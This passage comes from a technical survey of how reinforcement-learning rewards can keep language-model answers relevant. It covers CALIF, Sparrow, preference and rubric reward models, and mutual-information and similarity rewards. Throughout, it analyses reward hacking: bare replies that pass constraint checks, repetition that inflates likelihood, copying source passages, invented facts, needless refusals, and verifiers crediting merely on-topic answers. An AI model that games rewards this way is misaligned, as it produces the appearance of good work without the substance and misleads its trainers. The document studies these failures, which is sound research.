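CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) uses the reference model more selectively. It is based on the argument by Yoon and colleagues, given earlier, that the best response maximises log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) and that constraint checks stand in for only the first term. CALIF tries to restore the second term, the log probability of the response given the request alone. This is very low when the request is to explain a Python function and the response is just "config".

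To estimate the missing term, CALIF hides the constraint from the reference model and computes the average log-probability per token of the response:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the tokens before it. Averaging stops a long answer from scoring low just because it has more tokens. For models that write a chain of thought, the score includes only the final answer.

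Before training, the reference model writes two responses for each prompt. It writes y_0 after reading both the request and the constraint, and y_1 after reading only the request. CALIF then scores both responses with the constraint hidden, which gives two bounds, ℓ_0 and ℓ_1. The lower bound, ℓ_0, shows how natural an answer the original model managed while dealing with the constraint. The upper bound, ℓ_1, shows how natural its answer was without that burden. During training, the reward for a new response depends on where its own score ℓ falls:

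| Score of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ_0 | r_ver |
| Between ℓ_0 and ℓ_1 | r_ver + α if r_ver is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| Above ℓ_1 | 0 |

As before, r_ver is the share of constraints that the response satisfies. The bonus α is 0.1 in the main experiments. Because sampling is random, ℓ_0 is sometimes higher than ℓ_1. There is then no range where the bonus applies, so a response receives r_ver up to ℓ_1 and no reward above it.

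Suppose a prompt has one constraint, with ℓ_0 = −1.5 and ℓ_1 = −0.7. A bare reply that passes the check and scores −5 gets a reward of 1. A full answer that passes and scores −1.2 gets 1.1. A looping response that passes and scores −0.3 gets 0. A full answer that fails the check also gets 0, so the bare reply gets a higher reward than it does. CALIF protects relevance by giving different rewards to responses that pass.

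GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a bonus of 0.1 can have as much effect as a larger one. If all eight responses pass and four earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether α is 0.1 or 0.001. This may be why quality held up at every value of α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

Across the five model settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while response quality rose from 4.51 to 4.59. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of IF-RLVR's, but it did not lower quality as IF-RLVR did. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two methods' responses in pairs, CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied the rest. On three benchmarks that grade a broader range of requirements, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR beat them in 14.

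On Qwen3-1.7B, constraint satisfaction rose by 6.56 points with CALIF and by 0.78 points with the KL penalty that preserved quality equally well. CALIF also largely preserved quality without the KL penalty. The reference model evidently contains useful information about relevance, but keeping the trained model generally close to it is a poor way to use that information.

### When the likelihood score is the target

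CALIF needs both bounds because a policy can exploit the likelihood score too. Yoon and colleagues removed the bounds one at a time and also tried rewarding likelihood directly, with a bonus of α · exp(ℓ) for any response that satisfied at least one constraint. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, including the average ℓ and response length.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average ℓ | Length in tokens |
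|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Checks plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Without the lower bound, bare replies get the bonus as easily as full answers, and the results are close to those of IF-RLVR. Removing the upper bound makes responses longer and more predictable, and lowers quality by about half a point.

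The direct bonus was meant to restore the term missing from the reward, but it gave the worst results, with lower quality than using no likelihood term at all. The model wrote long, repetitive responses in which only 17.7% of two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71.3% for the original model. This is *likelihood inflation*, where responses become more probable without becoming better answers.

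Repetition works because a language model assigns high probability to a phrase once it has appeared several times. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −1.5, adding 900 tokens of repeated text at −0.1 each raises the average for the whole response to −0.24, although the added text tells the reader nothing new. The random digits in the earlier GRPO run probably avoided the KL penalty in a similar way.

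The upper bound blocks this route, but it gives 0 to any response that scores above ℓ_1, whether the response is repetitive or unusually clear. Stock replies may also fit inside the allowed range. Suppose a ten-token refusal begins with a token that is very unlikely under the reference model, at −7, and continues with nine predictable tokens at −0.1 each. Its average of −0.79 would earn the bonus under the bounds of −1.5 and −0.7. The steady quality scores suggest that such replies didn't become dominant in these experiments, but most IFTrain constraints would be hard to satisfy with a standard refusal.

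CALIF also assumes that the reference model already answers requests well. If that model misinterprets a request or refuses it needlessly, both bounds come from bad responses, and the bonus rewards similar ones. CALIF preserved a quality score of about 4 out of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, which leaves much room for improvement. The exact samples used to estimate the bounds matter less. Estimating the bounds from eight responses each gave quality scores of 4.04 with a narrower range and 4.00 with a wider one.

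All the models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models usually answer better from the start, which suits the method's main assumption, but they may also be better at finding responses that score well without answering. No one has tested which effect is stronger.

Extending CALIF to toxicity, repetition or language checks would require another way to decide how probable a relevant answer should be, not just a larger model. Ordinary prompts often have no constraint to hide, so y_0 and y_1 would be two samples from the same distribution. The lower bound would then exceed the upper bound about half the time, and otherwise the gap between them would be due to chance.

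## The view that a learned judgement of the whole answer should supply relevance

CALIF takes its standard of relevance from the original model, so it inherits that model's misunderstandings. The alternative is to learn the standard from people. Someone who compares an explanation of why the sea is salty with a remark about morning walks will choose the explanation, even if nobody has told them to consider relevance. A preference reward model trained on many such choices should learn to give low scores to replies that are irrelevant, condescending, padded or factually wrong, without a designer having to list these faults.

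The choices also show how much each fault matters. In the first GRPO example, the remark about walks scored higher on the three checks than a correct answer that slipped into French, a ranking hardly anyone would agree with. A designer who adds up separate checks has to find weights that rank replies sensibly on every kind of prompt, whereas a person comparing two replies weighs everything at once.

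Some earlier results fit this view. Saleh and colleagues' crowdworkers gave a poor rating to the bot that kept asking the same question. The *Rufus-Air* model improved at creative writing during the stage that used a preference reward model.

The main objection to this view is that a reward model can reproduce many human choices while paying little attention to the prompt, and the policy trains against the reward model's judgement rather than a person's.

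### Sparrow's reward

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, combined a learned judgement with narrower terms. They trained Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue agent from DeepMind that could search the web for evidence. Raters chose the best of several replies, and a preference reward model learned to predict their choices. In a separate task, raters tried to make the agent break one of 23 rules, and a rule reward model learned to estimate whether it had. For a reply y in a conversation x, the reward was

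R(x, y) = P(x, y) + (1/n) · Σ Q_i(x, y) − (a · T + b · I)

P is the preference score and Q_i is the score for following rule i, with n rules. Glaese and colleagues standardised these scores with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them. T is the number of tokens in the reply, and I is 1 if the reply is badly formatted and 0 otherwise. The constant a is small and b is large. Only the last bracket is calculated without using the conversation.

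Two of the rules dealt directly with relevance. One required Sparrow to stay on topic, and the other required it to address the user's queries clearly. These two had little influence because the rule term was an average over 23 rules. Suppose an off-topic reply scores three standard deviations below average on both of them and average on the rest. The rule term then falls by 6/23, or about 0.26 points. A preference score three standard deviations below average lowers the reward by 3 points, so Sparrow's relevance depended mostly on the preference model.

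To help that model penalise off-topic answers, Glaese and colleagues added a *distractor*, a reply taken at random from elsewhere in the data, to each comparison. They also kept a KL penalty to stop the policy from collapsing to a single high-scoring reply.

Training on the preference reward alone made raters prefer the agent's replies more often, but the agent also broke more rules. In the final tests, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. That figure covers the first 18 rules on the list, which deal with matters such as threats, medical advice and pretending to be human. None of them concerns relevance, so the result is weak evidence of how well the reward kept Sparrow on topic.

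### Adding a preference score to constraint checks

Pyatkin and colleagues proposed a learned score as a remedy for the damage that constraint checks had done. They wanted the checks to measure whether a response followed the constraint, and a preference reward model to measure whether it answered the prompt. With V for the reward from the checks and S for the preference score, the combined reward was:

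| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| V above 0 and S above 7 | V + 1 |
| V above 0 and S at or below 7 | V − 0.5 |
| V at or below 0 | V |

The scores came from the openly available Tülu 3 reward model, and 7 was roughly its average score over a large set of instructions. A policy gains nothing by raising S far above the threshold, which should limit how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

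The trained model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It avoided most of the 12-point AlpacaEval loss that followed training on the checks alone, but its IFBench score rose by 4.5 points instead of 19.1. Pyatkin and colleagues say that the model scores "slightly lower" on instruction following, which is fair for IFEval but understates the gap on IFBench. The comparison is also uneven, because the mixed run used 8 responses per prompt and 1,100 steps, while the paper's usual settings were 16 responses and about 2,000 steps. Less training may explain part of both the smaller IFBench gain and the smaller AlpacaEval loss.

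This reward helps when the policy samples a full answer that passes the constraint. Suppose a prompt has one constraint worth 1 point, and the policy samples a full answer that passes, a bare reply that passes and two full answers that fail. If the reward model scores only the full answers above 7, the rewards are 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the GRPO advantages are +1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76, so training strongly favours the full answer that passes. But if the constraint is hard and the policy samples no such answer, the rewards might be 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The bare reply then has an advantage of +1.73, even though the reward model gave it a low score.

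More constraints make the learned score less important. If each constraint is worth a point, a bare reply that meets four earns 3.5, while a full answer that meets two earns 3.

The fixed threshold also works only if a score of 7 means the same thing for every prompt. Pairwise training doesn't ensure this, because it fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (*Poolwise*, 2026) measured how much of the variation in reward models' scores lies between prompts, using HelpSteer2, a set of prompts with human-rated responses. The share was 64% for the Tülu 3 reward model, the highest of six models, and about zero for the human ratings. On some prompts, nearly every response may therefore score above 7, and on others nearly none. In both cases S adds the same amount to every response that passes the checks, so it can't separate full answers from bare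 replies.

### What comparisons can teach about relevance

People usually compare responses that a model wrote for the same prompt, and most such responses are on topic. Suppose a reward model's score has the form

r(x, y) = b(y) + m · t(x, y)

Here b(y) is the quality visible in the response alone, t is 1 if the response is on topic and 0 if it isn't, and m is how much the reward model cares about being on topic. If y_1 and y_2 are both on topic, then

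r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) = b(y_1) − b(y_2)

The relevance part cancels out of this difference. The pairwise loss depends only on the difference, so any value of m, including 0, fits the comparison equally well. The raters would have rejected an irrelevant reply, but few of the comparisons included one.

A reward model that ignores the prompt can also fit any preference that the responses alone explain, such as a preference for the clearer or more complete one. It fails only when a different prompt would have changed which response people preferred.

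This shows that a reward model can fit the data while neglecting the prompt. Whether trained models do neglect it has to be tested. These models start as language models, whose predictions already depend heavily on the preceding text, so they may use the prompt even if the comparisons rarely require it.

An experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski suggests that they do. The researchers trained reward models with 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2. Both responses in each pair came from the same prompt, and no mismatched responses were added. They then scored responses under randomly chosen wrong prompts. The average score dropped by about 2.0 standard deviations with the standard pairwise loss, and by about 2.8 when the models were trained to predict the human ratings instead. A few of the original responses may have been off topic, so pretraining may not explain the whole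 drop. But the algebra above is clearly too pessimistic as a forecast.

### Scoring solutions without the question

The best-known evidence for neglect comes from mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. They repeated the selection once with the question deleted and once with a question from another problem in its place.

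The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four benchmarks. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Llama models chose from 8 solutions generated by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model. An outcome model judges the whole solution, and a process model judges each step.

| Reward model | No selection | Correct question | No question | Wrong question |
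|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that the question matters little. The two Skywork rows seem to support this only weakly, because selection added just 2 or 3 points there, so there was little to lose. In the Llama rows, deleting the question removed between a fifth and a third of the benefit of selection, which is a real loss but smaller than most people would expect.

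The last column, however, is evidence that these reward models use the question when they are given one. A model that ignored the question would choose the same solution whichever question it received, but the wrong question removed the whole benefit for both Llama models and most of it for Skywork 7B. Changing only the numbers in a question also changed the scores considerably, especially on GSM8K.

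A missing question does less harm than a wrong one, probably in part because a worked solution usually repeats the relevant numbers and the goal. A reward model can reconstruct much of the problem from that. A wrong question contradicts the solution, which disturbs the scores.

The experiment provides limited evidence about relevance in chat. The reward models learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, not from human preferences. All the candidates tried to solve the same problem, so the selection test included no off-topic replies. Xu and colleagues also report the size of the changes in score but not their direction, so their results don't show whether a solution to the wrong problem would score lower.

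### Scoring responses under the wrong prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured that direction for six widely used reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored responses to 519 HelpSteer2 prompts, each under its own prompt and four others picked at random. They also tried three prompts that another language model had written for related but different tasks.

The table gives drops in standard deviations of each model's scores under the original prompts. The middle column gives the share of responses that scored higher under their own prompt than under all four random ones, which would be 20% by chance.

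| Reward model | Drop, random prompts | Own prompt scored highest | Drop, related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |

Some prompts might get high scores whatever the response. To check, the researchers replaced every response with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then beat the random ones no more often than chance. The drops in score under random prompts therefore come from the mismatch between prompt and response.

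Pyatkin and colleagues used the Tülu 3 model in their mixed reward, and its drop is by far the smallest. This is partly because the drop is measured in standard deviations across prompts, and the model's scores vary a lot from one prompt to another. GRPO, however, compares only responses to the same prompt. Measured in standard deviations within a prompt, the model's drop is about 1.8, while the other five models' drops range from 4.0 to 5.2. The mixed reward may therefore have relied on one of the weaker reward models available for protecting relevance, and a different one might give better results. Nobody has published that comparison for the mixed reward.

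How well the models detect relevance also depends on how the input is formatted. Five of the six models normally receive a special marker at the end of the text. Leaving it out reduced the drop in score under random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of them, and by 0.57 in the Tülu 3 model. A developer who makes a small formatting mistake could lose much of the relevance signal without noticing, because the scores would still look plausible.

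The same study includes a test similar to Xu and colleagues' deletion of the question. The researchers replaced every prompt with one generic instruction and compared average scores across prompts with average human ratings on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction. Hiding the prompt worsened the results far more than in the mathematics experiment, but the two tests measure different things. Xu and colleagues ranked solutions to one problem, while this correlation compares averages across many prompts.

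### Gross and subtle mismatches

A response to a random prompt is usually about a different subject, but most failures to answer are less obvious. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested much finer distinctions, using 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses in a set all deal with the same request but differ in style, such as how formal, technical or detailed they are. Each set also has four prompts, and a different response fits each one best. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

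A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same response all four times and be right exactly 25% of the time. The best of the 24 models tested was right 49.27% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which preferred the right prompt for 99% of responses in the random-prompt test, scored 49.16% on this one. The Tülu 3 model scored 39.26%. So these models use the prompt, but they often fail to infer from it which response is best.

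Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They added context to prompts, such as a criterion for the answer or a description of the user's situation. Existing preference models made better predictions with the added context but didn't take full account of it.

These findings are compatible with the large drops under wrong prompts. A change of subject is easy to detect because the response shares hardly any content with the prompt. When the wrong prompt is for a related task, they share some content, and the drop is smaller in all six models, though only barely in the Tülu 3 model. When all the responses deal with the right subject, judging them against the prompt requires finer distinctions, and the reward models are right much less often. Solutions to one mathematics problem are an extreme case, since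 the reward model can rank them fairly well from the solutions alone.

A preference reward model would therefore probably reject the remark about morning walks. It may also mark down the single-word reply "config", but perhaps because one word looks like a poor response to almost any prompt. Nonsense such as a list of required keywords would score poorly for the same reason. These replies have a low b(y), so the reward model can penalise them without interpreting the request.

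The hardest case is a fluent, substantial reply on the right subject that doesn't do what the user asked, such as three good paragraphs on how salty different seas are when the question was why the sea is salty. Such a reply has a high b(y). The related-task test comes closest to this case, and its results are somewhat encouraging, since five of the six models lowered their scores by 1.8 standard deviations or more. The RMGAP results are less encouraging, but RMGAP measures whether a response fits a style, not whether it answers the question.

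Both tests also use ordinary responses that nobody had optimised against the reward model. A policy in training keeps producing whatever scores well. Gao and colleagues' reward models also took the prompt as input, and performance on the true goal still fell once policies had trained against them for long enough. Suppose a response loses 3 points for being on the wrong subject. The policy can make up for this if it finds a style that adds more than 3 points to b(y) and that it can't use as easily in a real answer. A large drop in score on ordinary text makes such a style harder to find, but doesn't rule it out.

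### Training reward models on mismatched replies

Sparrow's distractors address the missing information directly. For a chosen reply with score r_c, another reply with score r_o and a distractor with score r_d, the main part of the loss is

−log( exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r_o) + exp(r_d)) )

Unlike an ordinary comparison, this one includes an off-topic reply, so the relevance part no longer cancels. The gradient that pushes the distractor's score down has size exp(r_d) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all three scores. This is 0.33 when the scores are equal, but only 0.035 when the distractor scores −1 and the other two replies score 2 and 1. Random distractors are therefore most useful while the reward model still has trouble telling subjects apart. They would add little for models that already score random mismatches several standard deviations lower, although they might improve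 one like the Tülu 3 model.

Replies to related tasks would make harder distractors, because a reward model can't reject them on subject alone. They also need more care, because a reply to a slightly different request is sometimes a good answer to the original one, and treating it as wrong would teach the model to reject good answers.

Pitis and colleagues used a different method, which keeps both responses and changes the context instead. Their dataset has more than 20,000 examples, arranged so that for every context there is another that reverses the preference. In one, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours nutritional facts and history, and the other favours the effect on the food industry. A scorer that ignores the criterion gives the same score difference d both times, so its total loss on the two examples is

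−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

This is lowest at d = 0, where the scorer is guessing. The scorer can do better only by reading the criterion. Recognising the subject doesn't help, because both essays are about pineapple on pizza. The method therefore trains a finer judgement that random distractors don't train.

Pitis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way. On the datasets they tested, it used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, two much stronger general models of the time. However, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the training data, and the researchers favoured clear cases over ambiguous ones. The results may therefore overstate how well the method would work on real requests, where the user's purpose is often less explicit.

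A designer can also try to separate the relevance part of an existing reward model's score without retraining it. One way is to score the response under its own prompt and subtract its average score under several other prompts:

r(x, y) − average of r(x′, y) over other prompts x′

Any term that depends only on the response, b(y), cancels in the difference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite several papers that look for mismatches in gaps between rewards, including a 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues. Their own analysis suggests that reward models contain plenty of information about whether a response matches its prompt. When they split scores into components, this match was the largest, at 4 to 18 times the effect of the response itself.

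The subtraction has drawbacks. With four other prompts, each response needs five scores instead of one. A reply that only repeats the question would fit no other prompt, so it could get a large difference without answering anything. The method also discards b(y), which includes clarity and much of what makes a solution correct. Xu and colleagues' Llama reward models, for example, kept more than two-thirds of their benefit with no question. A designer could keep both parts and weight them separately, but relevance would then be a separate term and no longer part of a single judgement of the whole answer.

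## The view that relevance needs its own term

Some researchers think a reward should score relevance in a separate term, next to terms for correctness, style and so on.

Supporters of a separate relevance term argue mostly that it lets developers see and change more. If a policy's replies start to look strange while its preference score keeps rising, developers can't tell from the score whether the replies have become more relevant, more polite or just longer. With a separate term, they can see when it falls, raise its weight without also rewarding politeness, and test it by giving it replies to the wrong question and counting its mistakes.

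Narrow questions may also be easier to answer. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that people agreed more often about specific errors in a long answer than about which of two long answers was better. A reward model trained on the overall choices predicted them correctly 57.2% of the time, while a model that judged which answer left out less information was right 70.9% of the time. Both were small models with about 2,800 training examples, so the gap may be much narrower for current reward models.

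*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a paper on sycophancy, notes that a single learned reward can give nearly the same score to a reply that gives in to the user and a correct one, which leaves training with nothing to separate them. It claims that splitting the reward into components guarantees different totals whenever one component disagrees. This isn't true of sums in general, because opposite differences can cancel, as they did when the remark about walks tied with two flawed answers.

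### Being on topic, attempting the task and answering correctly

A term called "relevance" can measure different things, as these replies to "Why is the sea salty?" show:

| Reply | On topic | Attempts the task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regular walks are good for the heart." | No | No | No |
| "The Dead Sea is almost ten times as salty as the ocean." | Yes | No | No |
| "Fish release salt as they breathe, and it builds up." | Yes | Yes | No |
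| "Rivers carry salt to the sea, and it stays when the water evaporates." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Being on topic is the easiest of the three to measure, but a reward for it gives the Dead Sea reply a full score. Distinguishing that reply from the one about fish requires some understanding of what the question asks for, and rejecting the one about fish requires knowing the answer.

### Mutual information

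In 2015, conversational models had a habit of giving replies that suit any message. They learned to predict likely replies, and "I don't know" is a likely reply to almost anything. In one model trained on film subtitles, four stock lines of this kind made up 32% of the output. To discourage them, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, scored a reply y to a message x by

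log p(y | x) − λ · log p(y)

The first part is how likely the reply is given the message, and the second is how likely it is without the message. A generic reply is likely in both cases, so the subtraction penalizes it most. At λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, which is the log of how many times more likely the message makes the reply.

The table works this out for two replies to "How old are you?" Li and colleagues report the values of log p(y | x), which are averages for their model. They don't report values for log p(y), so those are made up.

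| Reply | log p(y \| x) | log p(y) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | −0.79 | −0.90 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| "Twenty-five." | −1.64 | −2.90 | −1.64 | −0.19 | 1.26 |

The specific reply scores higher once λ exceeds 0.425. At λ = 1 it leads by 1.15, so if a designer used that score as a reward term, any weight above about 0.43 would make up for a half-point loss on the property checks.

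By Bayes' rule, the same score can be written, up to a constant that is the same for every reply, as

(1 − λ) · log p(y | x) + λ · log p(x | y)

The second part measures how easily someone could guess the message from the reply. "Twenty-five" suggests a question about age, while "I don't know" could follow almost any question.

Li and colleagues used the score to choose among replies, not to train the model. The subtraction also penalises ordinary fluent sentences, since these are likely even without a message, and the model began to choose ungrammatical ones. One remedy was to penalise only the first few words. Another was to generate many candidates in the usual way and rerank them with log p(x | y). In a comparison on Twitter messages, people preferred the reranked replies to the ordinary ones by a small but statistically significant margin. However, the raters had been instructed to prefer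 specific replies, which is close to what the score measures.

Some of the sample replies show the limits of specificity. Asked "How long does it take you guys to learn the drill?", the reranked model answered "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is on topic but doesn't answer the question. The other version's best candidates for the question about age included "Twenty-eight", "Five" and "15". All three respond to the question, but the formula doesn't favour a true answer.

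*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) turned mutual information into a reward. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes the calculation, which adds the two log-probabilities after scaling each by the length of the text it predicts:

(1/|y|) · log p(y | x) + (1/|x|) · log p(x | y)

The full reward was a weighted sum of the mutual-information term and two others. One of those two penalised replies that were likely to get a dull response, and the other penalised turns that resembled the same speaker's previous turn. Neither compared the reply with what the other speaker had just said, so only the first term discouraged changing the subject.

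A policy trained on this term can take a shortcut by restating the prompt instead of answering it. The reply "You want to know how old I am" makes the message very easy to guess, so it should score well on log p(x | y) without giving an age. The forward probability, log p(y | x), penalizes such replies only to the extent that people rarely talk that way. CALIF, which rewards a version of log p(y | x) alone, avoids this shortcut but needs an upper bound to stop the policy from writing predictable text.

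### Similarity of meaning

Copying the prompt is an even simpler shortcut when the reward measures similarity between embeddings, as one of Saleh and colleagues' dialogue rewards did. The problem arises even in paraphrasing, where closeness to the input is part of the goal. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a sentence copied word for word has a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, although it isn't a paraphrase. The paper therefore adds a reward for using different words. One version is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number that appear in either.

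That repair doesn't work for answering questions, because the combined reward would be very high for a response that only restates the question. "What makes ocean water taste of salt?" shares no words with "Why is the sea salty?", so it gets the full diversity score, and its meaning is almost identical.

A designer can avoid this by comparing the response with a reference answer instead of the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) does so with a threshold τ on the similarity s:

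| Similarity to the reference | Reward |
|---|---|
| s at or below τ | 0 |
| s above τ | (s − τ) / (1 − τ) |

With τ = 0.6, a response with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.75. A response that only shares the reference's subject might score 0.6 and earn nothing. The reward measures more than topic because the reference contains the answer. But every prompt needs a reference, and two sentences can have similar embeddings even if one says rivers bring the salt and the other says fish do.

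*WeaSuL* (2021), a method for training dialogue systems, uses a classifier in place of a similarity score. The classifier's examples of incoherent replies are random utterances from elsewhere in the data and real replies with their words scrambled. Like Sparrow's distractors, the random utterances mainly train the classifier to recognise a change of subject, so it is unlikely to learn that the Dead Sea reply fails to answer the question.

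### Rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

Wu and colleagues built the best-known reward with a separate relevance term. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions using passages that came with them. People marked the errors in a model's answers, and three reward models learned to detect them:

| Reward | Errors it detects | Unit it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
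| Factuality | Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input. It scores each part of a sentence +1 if it detects no error and −1 if it detects one. Training used PPO with a KL penalty. PPO is an older algorithm than GRPO and can credit each part of a response separately.

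Wu and colleagues also trained the same policy on a single preference reward. This greatly reduced factual errors, but human evaluators found more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence than before reinforcement learning. With the three separate rewards, factual errors fell further and relevance didn't get worse. The relevance model found no error in 51.3% of sentence parts before training, 48.2% after training on the preference reward, and 51.3% after training on the three rewards, so the separate term kept relevance from falling but didn't improve it. Overall, evaluators preferred the model trained on separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on the preference reward in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

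Wu and colleagues also removed one reward at a time. The scores below come from the reward models, on a development set:

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
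| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages into its answers. Copied text is usually true and contains most of what the reader needs, so it scores well on the other two rewards. Without the factuality reward, the model answered questions directly but made up many of the facts. It had the highest relevance score of all but was less factual than before training, which clearly separates attempting an answer from answering correctly.

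When the relevance weight rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the relevance score rose from 0.425 to 0.637 and factuality fell from 0.860 to 0.760. A developer can therefore use the weights to choose how much background an answer should contain, but none of the three settings was best on every measure.

*Learning as Conversation* (2022), a paper about a bot that teaches people by talking to them, compares a reward for covering the material with a reward for coherence. Each did worse when used alone. With only the coverage reward, the bot conveyed more information but became so incoherent that it did worse than the baseline. With only the coherence reward, it stayed coherent but was less informative.

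Penalising copying directly is not a good substitute for a relevance term. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies a reward for sentences that the supplied passages support. Copied sentences are more often supported than sentences the model writes itself, so copying raises the reward. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more often. With a penalty on copying, 67.4% of the content was vacuous and the model declined 64.5% of questions. Neither penalty checks whether a response answers the question, and an empty response has few unsupported sentences.

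Even Wu and colleagues' relevance term covers repetition and incoherence too, so a low score doesn't show which problem occurred. The model classified 69.6% of sentence parts correctly. All 20 mistakes in a sample concerned background information, where people might also disagree, and the model rarely rejected a direct answer. The term therefore measures something between staying on topic and attempting the task.

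### Criteria written for each prompt

Since 2025, many developers have replaced fixed categories of error with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. A language model called the *verifier* decides which criteria a response meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common form of the reward:

R(x, y) = Σ w_k · s_k(x, y) / Σ w_k

Here s_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight. A rubric for the question about the sea might give 3 points for stating that rivers carry dissolved salt to the sea and 2 for stating that evaporation leaves it behind. The Dead Sea reply would score 0, a reply that mentions only the rivers would score 0.6, and a full answer would score 1. Because the criteria contain parts of the answer, a rubric can measure correctness as well as whether the response attempts the task.

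This depends on how precisely the verifier applies the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit. The table shows the weighted share that all three rejected.

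| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weaker verifier was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with that verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

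Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly credited a criterion, and then grouped the explanations. In 21.1% of cases, the verifier had checked only whether the response was broadly on topic, not whether it made the required claim. That would be like crediting "Rivers and seas contain different amounts of salt" for the criterion about rivers. In another 32.9%, the response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors. A verifier can therefore apply a rubric written to test for a correct answer as if it tested only for topic.

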